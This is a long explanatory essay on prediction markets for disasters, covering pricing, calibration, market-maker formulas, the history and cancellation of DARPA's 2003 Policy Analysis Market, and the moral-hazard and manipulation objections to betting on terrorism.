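# Prediction markets on disasters: why they meet outrage or are quietly dropped, and what that means for forecasting AI risk

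## How a prediction market works and what can end one

A prediction market is a market in contracts whose payout depends on a future event, so people can read the price as a forecast. *Information Markets* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2006) describes an early one that academics at the University of Iowa's business school set up in the late 1980s to teach students about trading. Over four elections, its prices were closer to the result than the polls more than 75 percent of the time. The best-known public exchanges today are Kalshi, which is licensed by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain and takes traders from around the world. Large companies, including Google and Microsoft, have run private markets for their staff. Economists have also proposed prediction markets on wars, terrorist attacks and epidemics, and forecasters now use them for harm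 from artificial intelligence. The public may refuse to tolerate such a market, or the organisation that sets it up may lose interest in it.

### The event contract

Traders buy and sell event contracts, each of which pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a pandemic kills more than a million people in the next five years, and it trades at 7 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 12% expects 12 cents back for every 7 spent, so she has a reason to buy. A trader who thinks it is 3% has a reason to bet the other way, which on most exchanges means buying the matching "no" contract for about 93 cents. Purchases of "yes" push the price up and purchases of "no" push it down until nobody wants to trade further, so people read a price of 7 cents as a chance of about 7%. A disaster contract is an event contract on war, terrorism, mass death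 or a comparable harm.

Somebody must eventually decide whether the event happened and who gets paid. This step, called resolution, follows rules written in advance, which are hard to write well. The exchange TradeSports once took bets that the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would "depart" the Palestinian state before 2006. When Arafat fell ill in late 2004, traders argued over whether a trip to a Paris hospital or a death counted, and the exchange had to tighten the wording to say that death did and the hospital trip did not. Some outcomes can't be resolved however the rules are worded. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, give the extinction of the human race as their example of an outcome that nobody can measure afterwards. A contract on an AI catastrophe therefore has to name a smaller or earlier event that leaves people alive to be paid.

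### When 7 cents does not mean 7%

The case for trusting the price comes from the theory of efficient markets. Wolfers and Zitzewitz argue in *Prediction Markets* (2004) that in an efficient prediction market, no combination of polls and other information can improve on the price as a forecast. Real markets fall short of that in several ways.

Many of these markets are thin, meaning they have too few traders or too little money for anyone to trust the price. A quoted 7 cents may be one person's opinion from last week. Even with plenty of traders, the price need not equal their average belief. In a model by the economist Charles Manski, traders are indifferent to risk and each stake everything they have. As Bürgi, Deng and Whelan explain in *Makers and Takers* (2026), a price of p in that model is compatible with an average belief anywhere between p² and 2p − p², or 0.5% to 13.5% for a 7-cent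 contract. Under other assumptions about how people bet, the price is much closer to the average belief, so this range is an outer limit and probably a pessimistic one.

Fees widen the gap for cheap contracts. Until April 2025 Kalshi charged traders who accepted an existing offer 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price. At 7 cents this was a little under half a cent, or 6.5% of the stake. In a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's book, Wolfers and Zitzewitz give the example of an event with a true chance of 3%, where a dealer and a trader each have costs of 1 cent. The dealer buys at 2 cents and sells at 4. The trader then buys only if they think the chance is above 5% and sells only if they think it is below 1%. Traders whose estimates are roughly right therefore stay out, and those with extreme opinions set the price.

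A long wait for the outcome distorts prices even more. Somebody certain that the pandemic will not come can buy "no" at 93 cents and collect $1, a gain of 7.5%. Over five years that is about 1.5% a year, less than many savings accounts pay, so the well-informed sceptic does nothing and the price of "yes" stays at 7 cents. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, modelled this effect and then looked for it in 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and political ones only 10.9%. The distortion was worse more than 100 days before the outcome. Exchanges have since tried to reduce the cost of waiting. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions, and Polymarket pays 4% on positions in certain markets, "to keep long-term pricing accurate". At those rates the sceptic has some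 reason to trade, although either company can change its rate at any time.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Page and Clemen measured calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a market is well calibrated, about 7 in every 100 contracts priced at 7 cents pay out. Researchers have run this check on hundreds of millions of trades, and the most common finding is that cheap contracts are overpriced. On Kalshi, Bürgi and colleagues found that prices were good guides overall, but buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. Bartlett (2026) reports in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* that Kalshi traders systematically overbet "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no".

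The evidence does not support cutting every low price by the same fraction. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent. The loss fell to 6.3 cents when they counted each contract equally, and became a profit of 4.1 cents when they grouped related contracts by event and counted each event equally. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found that the error also depends on the subject and the time left. A political contract at 70 cents a week before the outcome corresponded to a chance of about 83%, while weather prices close to the deadline were too extreme. Le left out all prices below 5 cents, where contracts on rare disasters would often trade.

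The Brier score measures the accuracy of individual forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A 7% forecast scores 0.0049 if the event does not happen and 0.8649 if it does. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The post *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* reports an average of 0.025 for 7,661 resolved markets on that exchange.

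An average like that can hide the errors that matter most for disasters. If two of 100 possible disasters occur, a forecaster who always says 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0196, and one who always says 0% gets 0.0200, which is barely worse. Calibration is also hard to judge. If 100 independent disaster contracts trade at 2 cents and none pays out, the price may still have been right, since a true chance of 2% produces that result about 13% of the time. A disaster market needs a very long record before anyone can tell from results alone whether its prices were good.

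### Why use a market at all

Markets still have advantages over meetings and official forecasts. People in meetings keep things to themselves, often because contradicting a superior is risky, and the law professor Cass Sunstein, in another chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's collection, argues that this is a main reason deliberating groups go wrong. An anonymous market pays the person who knows something and acts on it. It also gives strong conviction more weight, because a trader with good information can place a larger bet and move the price further, whereas a committee has no obvious way to weigh one member's certainty against another's guess. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a 2021 report by Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland for the lending company Upstart, illustrates what a company hopes to gain with the standard example of an engineer who knows that a deadline is unrealistic. The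 report adds that this information is worth very little if it doesn't change any decision.

Trading may not be the only way to get these benefits. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) had people state a probability from 0 to 100 before each trade on a geopolitical question, then combined these probabilities by formula. They report "surprising informational value" in simply asking people for their beliefs. For an organisation choosing a method, the fair comparison is between a market and a well-run survey of the same people, which is a harder test than beating last year's official forecast.

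Markets also differ in what traders stake and who may trade. Real money attracts people who expect to profit, but it also brings in gambling and financial law. The Iowa exchange agreed to cap each position at $500 in return for a letter from the CFTC saying that the agency would take no action against the exchange. Other markets use play money, points without cash value that the operator sometimes links to prizes. Wolfers and Zitzewitz cite a comparison of two exchanges over the 2003 American football season in which play-money and real-money prices were about equally well calibrated. This result may not carry over to duller or grimmer subjects, because football has many fans who enjoy predicting it. An internal market is open only to the staff of one company or agency. Its traders may know things that outsiders do not, but there are few of them, and they have other work besides trading.

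### The market maker

When a market has few traders, a buyer may find nobody willing to sell. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, set out to solve this thin-market problem, and the resulting method, the logarithmic market scoring rule, is now the usual solution. It is a formula for a market maker, a program that always offers to trade and whose losses a sponsor covers. Goldhaber and Rogers's *Arithmancer*, open-source software for internal company markets, uses the rule, as did several firms that sold prediction-market software in the 2000s.

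The program keeps track of q_i, the number of shares that traders hold in each outcome i, and computes

C = b ln(Σ exp(q_i/b))

where b is a number that the sponsor chooses. A trader who changes the holdings pays the difference between the new C and the old one. The price of outcome i at any moment is exp(q_i/b) divided by the sum of the same term over all outcomes, so the prices always add up to $1.

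A disaster contract with b = $100 might open at 2%. To set that price, the program starts as though traders already held about 389 more "no" shares than "yes" shares. The "no" term is then 49 and the "yes" term 1, so the price of "yes" is 1/50 and C is 100 × ln 50, or $391.20. A trader who believes the chance is 10% buys "yes" shares until the price reaches 10%. This takes about 170 shares, which raise the "yes" term to 49/9, or about 5.44. C rises to $399.72, so the trader has paid about $8.50, or 5 cents a share on average.

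*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) gives a shortcut for calculating a trader's profit or loss. A trader who moves an outcome's probability from old to new earns b × ln(new/old) if that outcome occurs, which is a loss if the trader lowered the probability. The table applies this formula to four corrections at b = $100, assuming each new price is the true probability.

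| Price of "yes" moves | Trader's result if the event happens | Trader's result if it does not | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | +$160.94 | −$8.52 | $8.43 |
| 2% to 0.5% | −$138.63 | +$1.52 | $0.82 |
| 50% to 58% | +$14.84 | −$17.44 | $1.29 |
| 50% to 90% | +$58.78 | −$160.94 | $36.81 |

Traders earn little by correcting the price of a rare event. A trader who discovers that a disaster has a 10% chance when the market price implies 2% can expect to make $8.43. That is more than the $1.29 expected from an eight-point move starting at 50%, but it will not pay for a week of research. Correcting an overpriced danger is even less rewarding, since a trader who brings the price down from 2% to 0.5% risks $139 to win $1.52. On these terms, one would expect unlikely disasters to stay overpriced for a long time.

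The sponsor can raise b. At b = $10,000, the fivefold correction is worth $843 on average. The post *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* argues that b should measure how important the question is. Chen and Pennock call the choice "more art than science" in practice, because a few trades move the price a lot when b is small and hardly move it when b is large.

For a given outcome, the sponsor's loss depends only on the opening and closing prices, however many people trade in between. If the disaster happens and traders had already pushed the price close to 100%, the sponsor loses b × ln(1/0.02), about $391. If it does not happen, the sponsor can lose at most $2.02. If the 2% opening price is accurate, the sponsor should expect to lose no more than $9.80 on average, which is cheap for a forecast. But nearly all of the possible loss falls due when the disaster strikes, and the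 money goes to people who bet on it. The rarer the event seems at the start, the larger the possible loss. A market that opens at 0.1% can cost its sponsor $691 at the same b. This matters little to a company forecasting sales, but a government agency running a market on attacks would be paying the winning bettors in the week after one.

### Two ways a market ends

A market can lose its legitimacy, meaning that the public, legislators and regulators no longer accept that it may exist. In 2003 the Pentagon cancelled a planned market on political events and terrorism in the Middle East in a single day, before it opened. A market can also lose its durability, the ability to keep running and having its forecasts used after the founders leave and the novelty wears off. Most company markets ended this way. Yagudin and colleagues found that firms typically ran them for a short time and dropped them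 after the first trials, including some whose forecasts had beaten the firm's own.

Forecast quality does not determine whether a market keeps its permission to operate or its users. The Pentagon project ended before it had produced any forecasts, and several of the company markets ended despite good ones. The Iowa exchange kept both its permission and its users for decades while trading small sums on elections, a subject that offends few people and recurs on a schedule.

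The two endings also leave different evidence. A political cancellation produces dated speeches, letters and newspaper reports. When a company market fades, employees stop logging in and a manager declines to renew the project, and often nobody writes down why. Yagudin and colleagues point out that academics who stop studying these markets seldom publish their reasons either, so the published record makes internal markets look more successful than they were.

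## The Policy Analysis Market, planned in 2001 and cancelled in 2003

The Pentagon cancelled the Policy Analysis Market in a day. Researchers had worked on it for almost two years with money from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative technology for the US Defense Department. Much of what outsiders know about the planning comes from Robin Hanson, an economist who helped design the market and keeps an online archive about it. Hanson has a personal stake in the story, but documents and news reports from 2003 mostly support his account of the design. They contradict him on several points about the cancellation, including the date the official in charge resigned.

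### From a research call to Poindexter's office

In 2000 Michael Foster, who ran the National Science Foundation's quantum computing programme, persuaded DARPA to fund research on prediction markets. According to Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, the agency's first call for proposals, in May 2001, in effect asked researchers to show that a method with a good record on elections and printer sales would also work on military problems. Two small firms won grants. Neoteric Technologies worked with professors at the University of Iowa, home of the election market. Net Exchange, a San Diego company founded by the Caltech professor John Ledyard, brought in Hanson and David Porter of George Mason University, and later the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm that rates political and economic conditions by country.

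Net Exchange specialised in combinatorial markets, where people trade packages of items instead of single items. Its summary in the federal grant record, *Electronic Market-Based Decision Support*, proposes estimating military instability abroad so that the United States can station its troops more efficiently, and does not mention terrorism. DARPA paid the company $194,750 under a first contract that began in October 2001, and agreed to pay $425,000 under a second from March 2003. Hanson instead gives $100,000 for each six-month stage and $750,000 for a two-year stage, but he seems to be remembering the original budget.

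Between the two contracts, the project came under John Poindexter, a retired admiral notorious for his role in the Iran-Contra affair. DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, hired him after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to run a new Information Awareness Office. Poindexter had been President Reagan's national security adviser during the affair, in which officials sold arms to Iran to finance Nicaraguan rebels. A jury convicted him of lying to Congress, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. In a 2007 interview, published as DARPA's *Dr. Tony Tether*, Tether recalled taking Poindexter to meet a senior Pentagon official beforehand because he knew the appointment was sensitive.

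The office's main project was Total Information Awareness, software to search government and commercial databases for signs that terrorists were preparing an attack. DARPA moved Foster's small programme into the office in 2002 and named it Futures Markets Applied to Prediction, or FutureMAP. By the summer of 2003 six more research teams had grants of $100,000 each, and the administration was asking Congress for another $8 million over two years.

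### Eight countries, five quantities

The designers first planned to cover instability around the world. They narrowed the market to the Middle East because the Economist Intelligence Unit charged a high price for judging afterwards how much instability each country had seen, which was needed to settle the bets. *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney, 2004), an outside assessment by a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, lists the eight countries that remained: Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey.

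For each country and each quarter of the year, traders would forecast five quantities:

- its military activity
- its political instability
- its economic growth
- US military activity there
- US financial involvement there

That makes 40 forecasts a quarter. Four more contracts would cover US economic output, world trade, US military casualties and Western casualties of terrorism, and the team left room for a few miscellaneous items. Hanson puts the total at "a hundred or so" base markets. At 44 a quarter, that covers a little over two quarters, but Looney describes four quarters open at once, which would have needed about 176, so one of the two figures is imprecise. Contracts on single events, such as US recognition of Palestine, would be added later, as situations arose.

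Traders could also bet on combinations of these outcomes, and Hanson calls this the most important part of the plan. The project's website explained it with an example that Looney reproduces, in which the prices are invented:

| | Iraqi regime survives a month of war | Iraqi regime does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy falls | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Jordan's monarchy survives | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
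| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

A contract on the fall of the monarchy alone costs 35 cents. Dividing 0.30 by 0.50 gives a 60% chance that the monarchy falls if the Iraqi regime survives, and dividing 0.05 by 0.50 gives a 10% chance if the regime collapses. Separate markets on Iraq and Jordan could not show an analyst that traders think the monarchy is more likely to fall if the Iraqi regime survives.

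The team hoped to use such prices to judge policies, for instance by estimating how a withdrawal of US troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there, then stability in neighbouring countries, then the price of oil. Prices are harder to use this way, because if Washington would withdraw only once Saudi Arabia was calm, traders would put a low price on "instability, given withdrawal" even if the withdrawal itself made the country less stable.

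A hundred yes-or-no questions have about 10³⁰ possible joint outcomes, so a trader would almost never find another person to bet against on the same combination. The team therefore chose a market maker to take the other side. Because the team had budgeted only $50,000 to cover the market maker's losses, it limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. Looney gives a limit of $100, which may refer to a trader's whole investment.

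### The laboratory tests

In Net Exchange's first full test, a dozen students traded for real money over a few days in a combinatorial market much like the company's earlier ones, which had no such market maker. They made only about a dozen trades in total, and Hanson calls this "a serious failure".

The team then compared two new trading mechanisms with a traditional one in the laboratory. In five minutes, six traders set the 255 independent prices (2⁸ − 1) needed to cover every combination of eight yes-or-no questions. The combinatorial market maker was the most accurate, and Net Exchange spent most of its second contract building a full-scale version. It had also run experiments from the start on whether traders could manipulate prices, since this was a common worry.

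The experiments showed that a handful of people could fill in a very large table of prices. The market never opened, so nobody tested whether traders would know anything useful about Syrian politics. Neoteric did not get past a few demonstration markets, on SARS and on the government's colour-coded threat level, and had not chosen its topics when the programme ended. Hanson dates that demonstration to June 2002, several months before the first cases of SARS, so he has either the date or the topic wrong.

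The designers worried that they would not attract enough traders for a meaningful test. They considered running the market inside government, with officials as traders, but chose a public website instead because agencies had legal difficulty making conditional payments to one another and no single agency was strongly interested.

### 28 and 29 July 2003

By then Poindexter's office was in serious trouble in Congress. Belasco (2003), in *Total Information Awareness Programs*, a Congressional Research Service report, dates the controversy over the office's database project to late 2002. Early in 2003 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, won passage of a law barring the Pentagon from deploying the technology without Congress's approval. That summer the Senate's defence spending bill removed all funding for the project, and with it the funding for FutureMAP. The House bill kept the money, so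 negotiators from the two chambers would have to settle the difference in September.

On 20 May DARPA sent Congress a report on the office's work. It described FutureMAP as a market in two contracts, one paying $1 if an attack takes place and the other paying $1 if it does not. In June the Net Exchange team began giving talks and telling people about its website. The company's president, Charles Polk, had put a sample trading screen in the page's background. To make it more interesting, he included the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a missile attack by North Korea as example events. Registration was due to open on Friday 1 August.

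On the morning of Monday 28 July, Wyden and Senator Byron Dorgan of North Dakota held a press conference. In the transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), Dorgan reads out the examples and calls the plan "unbelievably stupid", and Wyden describes a federal betting parlour on atrocities. Both said repeatedly that they did not know the details. "We are basing today's statement on the Web site alone," Wyden told reporters. He had met Poindexter's boss twice about the wider programme but had never discussed the market with the agency. He said a letter asking for details had gone unanswered. The senators also wrote to Poindexter demanding that he close the project.

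Dorgan said the next day that the Pentagon took the sample page down within a couple of hours. In his Senate floor speech on Monday, printed in the Congressional Record's *DARPA and the Futures Market* (2003), he added a biological attack on Israel to the list of possible bets. ABC's evening news carried the story that night. Hanson traces the Israel example to DARPA's May report.

On Tuesday the New York Times put the market on its front page. The deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, first learned of it from a newspaper on his way to a Senate hearing, according to that day's report in The Washington Times (2003). Tom Daschle, the leader of the Senate Democrats, said on the Senate floor that he had thought it was a hoax. Senior Republicans also objected. Bill Frist, the majority leader, asked two committee chairmen to remove the funding, and Pat Roberts, who chaired the intelligence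 committee, called the idea absurd.

John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, spoke to Tether by telephone. At 11.26 that morning, Washington time, the Dow Jones newswire cited the chairman of a Senate panel as saying that the Pentagon would abandon the plan. The time comes from Hanson's list of news stories, *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market*. Reuters reported the same news from Wolfowitz within the hour. Hanson credits the announcement to the secretary of defense, but Wolfowitz, his deputy, made it.

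In DARPA's press release, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), Tether said that the programme had always faced difficult questions, including whether adversaries could manipulate the market and whether people would keep trading once the authorities were using the prices to stop attacks. Net Exchange's researchers had been studying the first question for more than a year. The second is a problem for any market on preventable harms, because the government may act on a price and so make it wrong.

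Poindexter's resignation letter is dated 12 August, two weeks after the cancellation, according to beSpacific's *Resignation Letter of John M. Poindexter*. The press received it the next day, and CBS News' *Poindexter Quits Over Betting Flap* reports that he set his departure for 29 August. Hanson writes that he resigned the day after the cancellation, which would be 30 July. But on 31 July an unnamed defence official told AFP, in *Poindexter to resign* (2003), that Poindexter had decided to go and expected to offer his resignation within a few weeks. Wyden's office put out a statement the same day that already referred to the "Poindexter resignation", which may explain how the wrong date spread. While the resignation was pending, the betting exchange TradeSports offered a contract on whether he would still have his job at the end of the month, according to Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet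 on the future* (2003).

### The senators' claims and the actual plan

Hanson says the senators "falsely" accused the team of planning bets on individual terrorist attacks. The table compares the senators' main claims over the two days with the market's design.

| The senators' claim | The plan |
|---|---|
| Traders could bet on Arafat's assassination | It appeared on the sample screen, but Looney notes that assassinations were not on the official list of likely markets |
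| Traders could bet on the overthrow of the king of Jordan | Close to the plan, which included quarterly contracts on events such as a change of regime in Syria |
| Traders could bet on terrorist attacks | No contract on a single attack, but one on total Western casualties of terrorism |
| Traders could bet on the number of US soldiers killed | Correct |
| Anyone could join anonymously, even terrorists | The website asked only for a username and a deposit, and DARPA would not see identities. Hanson says that the first traders would be 100 testers with $100 each from the project |
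| The programme would cost $8 million | That sum was for two more years of all FutureMAP research. Wyden himself put the cost of this market at about $750,000 |
| Losers would pay the winners, and the government would pay nothing | The government would have subsidised traders with up to $50,000 |

Hanson is right about single attacks, and Looney, who had no stake in the project, agrees with him. But the senators' description was closer to the plan than the word "falsely" suggests. Two of the contracts were based on counts of dead or wounded people. The senators also fairly represented what the public could read, since the website announced that trading would start on 1 October, with at least 10,000 traders by January. The team later switched to Hanson's smaller trial, due to start in September, because its funding was uncertain. Dorgan unintentionally gave some evidence for the smaller trial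 when he quoted the head of the project telling the Wall Street Journal that signing up "the first 100" would be easy.

Sources differ on who was supposed to trade. Net Exchange's contract described participants from universities, the press, research institutes and government, while Polk told MSNBC (2003) that the market was for Middle East experts. The website did not mention this restriction. Wyden had expected the defence that the market was for experts, and said on Monday that the site "throws this open".

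The actual stakes gave little support to his worry that terrorists would raise money this way. At the five-cent price in his example, a $100 bet would have won $1,900.

### Why it ended in a day

Hanson and Poindexter both blamed the sample screen. Hanson told Nextgov that some senators had spun "unfortunate examples" into betting on terrorism, and Poindexter wrote in his resignation letter that a contractor had used "extremely bad examples that had not been approved". The examples gave the senators their opening, but a tamer screen would still have left them plenty to object to. The website used the fall of the Jordanian monarchy to teach visitors about combinations. DARPA had described the programme to Congress as a market in attacks, and it did so again in the release announcing the cancellation. The focus on terrorism came from the office that housed the project, and DARPA never presented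 the market in the duller terms of its own grant.

The fight over Total Information Awareness explains the timing. Senator Ron Wyden said he was acting that week because registration was about to open and negotiators would soon decide whether to keep the Senate's ban on funding. In his office's release, *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), he called the cancellation "another step toward shutting down the entire TIA program". FutureMAP might well have lost its funding without any press conference, as the rest of the office did two months later. But Net Exchange's contract ran until March 2004, so a small trial could perhaps have started on money DARPA had already committed.

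Neither this fight nor Poindexter's reputation explains how quickly the Pentagon cancelled the market. The database project had the same director and the same chief opponent in the Senate, yet it survived for most of a year after the controversy began, while the market lasted one day. The market was much smaller, so the Pentagon gave up little by dropping it, but the comparison suggests that the idea of profiting from violent death itself hurt the market. Republican leaders had no obvious reason to embarrass a Republican administration, and they objected to the market itself. Frist wrote that he could not conceive of any reason for the government to take part in it. In August, Dorgan said that Poindexter had never been the issue (*Senators Want Poindexter's Shop Closed*, 2003), although Daschle and Senator Richard Durbin had brought up Iran-Contra on the floor on the day of the cancellation.

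On 28 July DARPA issued a written defence, which The Washington Times (2003) quoted at some length, so Hanson's complaint that "DARPA said nothing" is wrong as it stands. The agency argued that futures markets often beat expert opinion and that this one would help analysts "predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks". In the quoted passages it did not correct the senators or mention the economic contracts, the limit on bets or the 100 testers, and by talking about terrorist attacks it more or less accepted their description. Hanson also says that nobody in Congress asked the team whether the accusations were true or whether it could drop the offending parts. The transcript of the press conference fits this, as the senators told reporters to take their questions about the details to DARPA.

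The market was probably left defenceless mainly because no agency wanted its forecasts. That was one of two reasons the designers opened it to the public, and public, anonymous trading gave the senators their argument about terrorists. It also meant that on 29 July nobody in government could say they had a use for the prices. Wolfowitz had never heard of the project and told senators, "I share your shock". Tether had a far larger programme to protect, and he later said he nearly lost the whole agency in the row over the database project. Looney's assessment suggests one reason the intelligence agencies had been lukewarm. He thought the market would work best on general economic and political questions, and much less well on the immediate threats that concerned them most.

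Outside support came too late to save the market. Hanson's press list shows that the economists Hal Varian, in the New York Times, and Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, in the Washington Post, published articles on the idea on 31 July, two days after the market was cancelled. Joseph Stiglitz attacked the idea in the Los Angeles Times the same day.

In November 2003 Net Exchange was planning to open the market without the government the following spring, according to Route Fifty's *Terrorism futures market gets second lease on life* (2003). In 2004 Looney considered the project dead and proposed a closed version for the government's own analysts and perhaps a few selected outsiders. Intelligence agencies did later try internal markets.

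## The objections to betting on terrorism and the replies

Senators attacked the Policy Analysis Market on moral and practical grounds, and seldom separated the two. Economists have since answered several of the practical objections, in some cases with experiments. Whether those answers hold depends on how much traders can stake, whether anyone checks who they are, and what they bet on. An objection that fails against the Pentagon's small trial may therefore still hold for a large public exchange.

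### Profiting from death

Wyden made the moral case most plainly, saying that "betting on terrorism is morally wrong" and that academic discussion of how well markets predict misses the point (*Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference*). Richard Durbin asked how Americans would react if a foreign country opened betting on the assassination of American officials (Congressional Record, 2003). Dorgan asked how the king of Jordan, an ally, would feel on learning that the Pentagon had set up a betting site that used his overthrow as an example. Daschle wanted the administration to apologise to the families of people killed on 11 September 2001. The senators thought that a government insults people when it invites strangers to make money on their deaths, an objection that doesn't depend on the market causing an attack.

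Alvin Roth, a Stanford economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2012 for his work on designing markets, thinks economists should take such reactions seriously. He argues in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007) that distaste for a transaction can limit a market as firmly as technology does. Californians voted in 1998, by 60 to 40, to ban restaurants from serving horse meat, although nobody had to eat it. Such attitudes change slowly. Roth points out that people once widely condemned lending money at interest and were less troubled than we are by slavery. Strong distaste therefore doesn't prove that a market is wrong, but its sponsor can't expect to outlast it.

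Roth currently defines a repugnant transaction as one that all the parties are willing to make but that other people think nobody should allow, on moral or religious grounds (Stanford University, 2026). A terrorism contract fits this definition only partly, because the buyer and seller agree to the bet but the people whose deaths decide who gets paid have not. The objection to it therefore has a firmer basis than the one behind France's ban on dwarf tossing, another of Roth's examples, where the person thrown consents.

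The psychologist Philip Tetlock (not the Paul Tetlock who edited *Information Markets* with Hahn) has studied why such objections resist argument. He uses the term "taboo trade-off" for exchanging something people hold sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a transplant for a five-year-old boy or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of an administrator who decided slowly, even one who then saved the boy. When the choice was between the boy and another sick child, they thought better of an administrator who decided slowly.

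A patient cost-benefit defence may make a terrorism market's sponsor look worse, so the sponsor should probably present the choice as one between lives and other lives. DARPA tried this when it spoke of preventing attacks. But the market's website carried the line that taking part "should prove engaging and may prove profitable", which Dorgan read aloud to reporters.

Defenders usually reply that traders need not want anyone to die. A writer for the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, considers a comparison with sports fans, who hope their team wins without hoping that the other side's supporters suffer. The writer finds the comparison harder to accept for bets on a named person's death or on nuclear war, which would directly cause mass death. Defenders can add that people who bet "no" profit when nobody is killed, and that shareholders in arms companies already profit from war.

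These replies rebut the charge that most traders wish for an attack, but they do not answer Dorgan's question about the king of Jordan, which concerns the government that offers the bet. His objection holds against a government that runs a public cash market in killings, though a good enough forecast might still outweigh it. Roth told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that trade-offs still exist when people refuse to talk about them. He also helped design kidney exchanges, in which patients with incompatible donors swap donors. Many people who reject a market in organs accept these exchanges because nobody pays for a kidney. A forecasting contest without cash might likewise ease the objection to disaster contracts, at least for people who object mainly to the money.

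### Paying people to cause attacks

Daschle asked how long it would be before traders were investing "in a way that would bring about the desired result". Econlib's *Viscusi on Risk* (2007) quotes an interview in which the economist Kip Viscusi made the same point, that someone who can win a lot of money by betting on an attack may have a reason to launch one. Economists call this moral hazard, the incentive to cause or permit a harm because one profits from it. The incentive depends on how much a bettor can win.

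Suppose the Pentagon's designers had put their whole $50,000 subsidy, far more than any single contract would have received, behind one contract on an attack, opening at 2%. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, the parameter b, which sets how much money it takes to move the price, would have been about $12,800. The table compares that market with an imaginary public exchange where b is $5 million and nobody checks who is trading.

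| The attacker's trade | Stake | Gain if the attack happens |
|---|---|---|
| One $30 bet in the Pentagon's market | $30 | $1,390 |
| About 18 such bets, which raise the price from 2% to 6% | $533 | $14,000 |
| The same rise, from 2% to 6%, on the large exchange | $208,000 | $5.5 million |

The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, estimated that the plotters spent $400,000 to $500,000. A gain of $14,000 would not pay for an operation like that. It might cover a cruder attack, but it is a small reward for risking death or life in prison. The winning accounts would also give investigators a lead. On the large exchange, however, the bet would repay the cost of the 2001 attacks more than ten times over.

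Bryan Caplan, an economist who works with Hanson at George Mason University, replied to Viscusi on Econlib that ordinary financial markets already offer easier ways to profit from terrorism, and that the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anyone had used them. The commission investigated suspicious trades made just before the attacks, including large purchases of put options on United Airlines, which gain value when the share price falls. It traced 95% of one day's purchases to a single American investment institution that had no conceivable tie to al-Qaeda and had also been buying shares in American Airlines.

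Caplan's comparison is less reassuring for a deep market than for a small one. Shares in American Airlines' parent company fell 39% on the day trading resumed. Somebody who had sold $208,000 of them short, by selling borrowed shares and buying them back after the fall, would have made about $82,000. The same stake on the imaginary exchange would win more than 60 times as much. Options could have narrowed the gap, but they trade through brokers who have to check who their customers are.

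The moral-hazard objection therefore fails against the Pentagon's trial but grows stronger as stakes and anonymity increase. Al-Qaeda's failure to trade in 2001 is also weak evidence about people with other motives, such as a criminal who wants money or an official who has bet on a raid that he could stop. Insurance law deals with a similar temptation by requiring an insurable interest, meaning that the buyer must stand to lose from the event. Event contracts have no such rule, and on today's exchanges some traders have apparently used inside knowledge to bet on wars.

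### Moving the price to mislead officials

Wyden also feared that terrorists would trade to "mislead American authorities about their plans". Hanson, Porter and Ryan Oprea tested whether manipulators could mislead a market in a laboratory study published in 2006. As Deck, Lin and Porter describe it in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011), each share paid one of three amounts, chosen at random. Half the traders learned one amount that the share would not pay, and the other half learned the other, so together they had enough information to work out the payout. In some sessions, certain traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price, which gave them a reason to push prices up. The other traders knew which way the manipulators were pushing and allowed for it, and the manipulators failed to make prices less accurate.

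In a follow-up experiment by the same three researchers and two colleagues, outsiders who could not trade watched the market and guessed whether a share was worth 0 or 100. Manipulators earned a bonus if the outsiders guessed a particular value, so they tried to shift prices. The outsiders still guessed as accurately as they did without manipulators.

*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) gives a theory of how manipulators might even make prices more accurate. Someone who trades to distort a price tends to lose money to people who know better. If others cannot tell which way the manipulator wants to push the price, his presence makes good information more profitable, so more people look for it and the price becomes more accurate on average. This works only if traders can learn more than they already know, which is plausible for Jordan's economy but doubtful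 for a secret plot.

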